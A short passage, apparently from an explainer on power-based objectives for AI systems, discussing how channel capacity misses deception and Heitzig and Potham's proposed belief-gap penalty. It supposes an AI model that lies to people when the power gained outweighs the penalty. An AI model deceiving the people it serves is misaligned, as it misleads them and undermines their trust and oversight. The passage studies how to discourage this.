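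Channel capacity doesn't depend on what people believe, so it wouldn't reflect the deception either. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant's model predicts. They note that this would also encourage the assistant to share its model with people. How much extra power justifies a lie would then depend on the size of the penalty, which their axioms don't determine.
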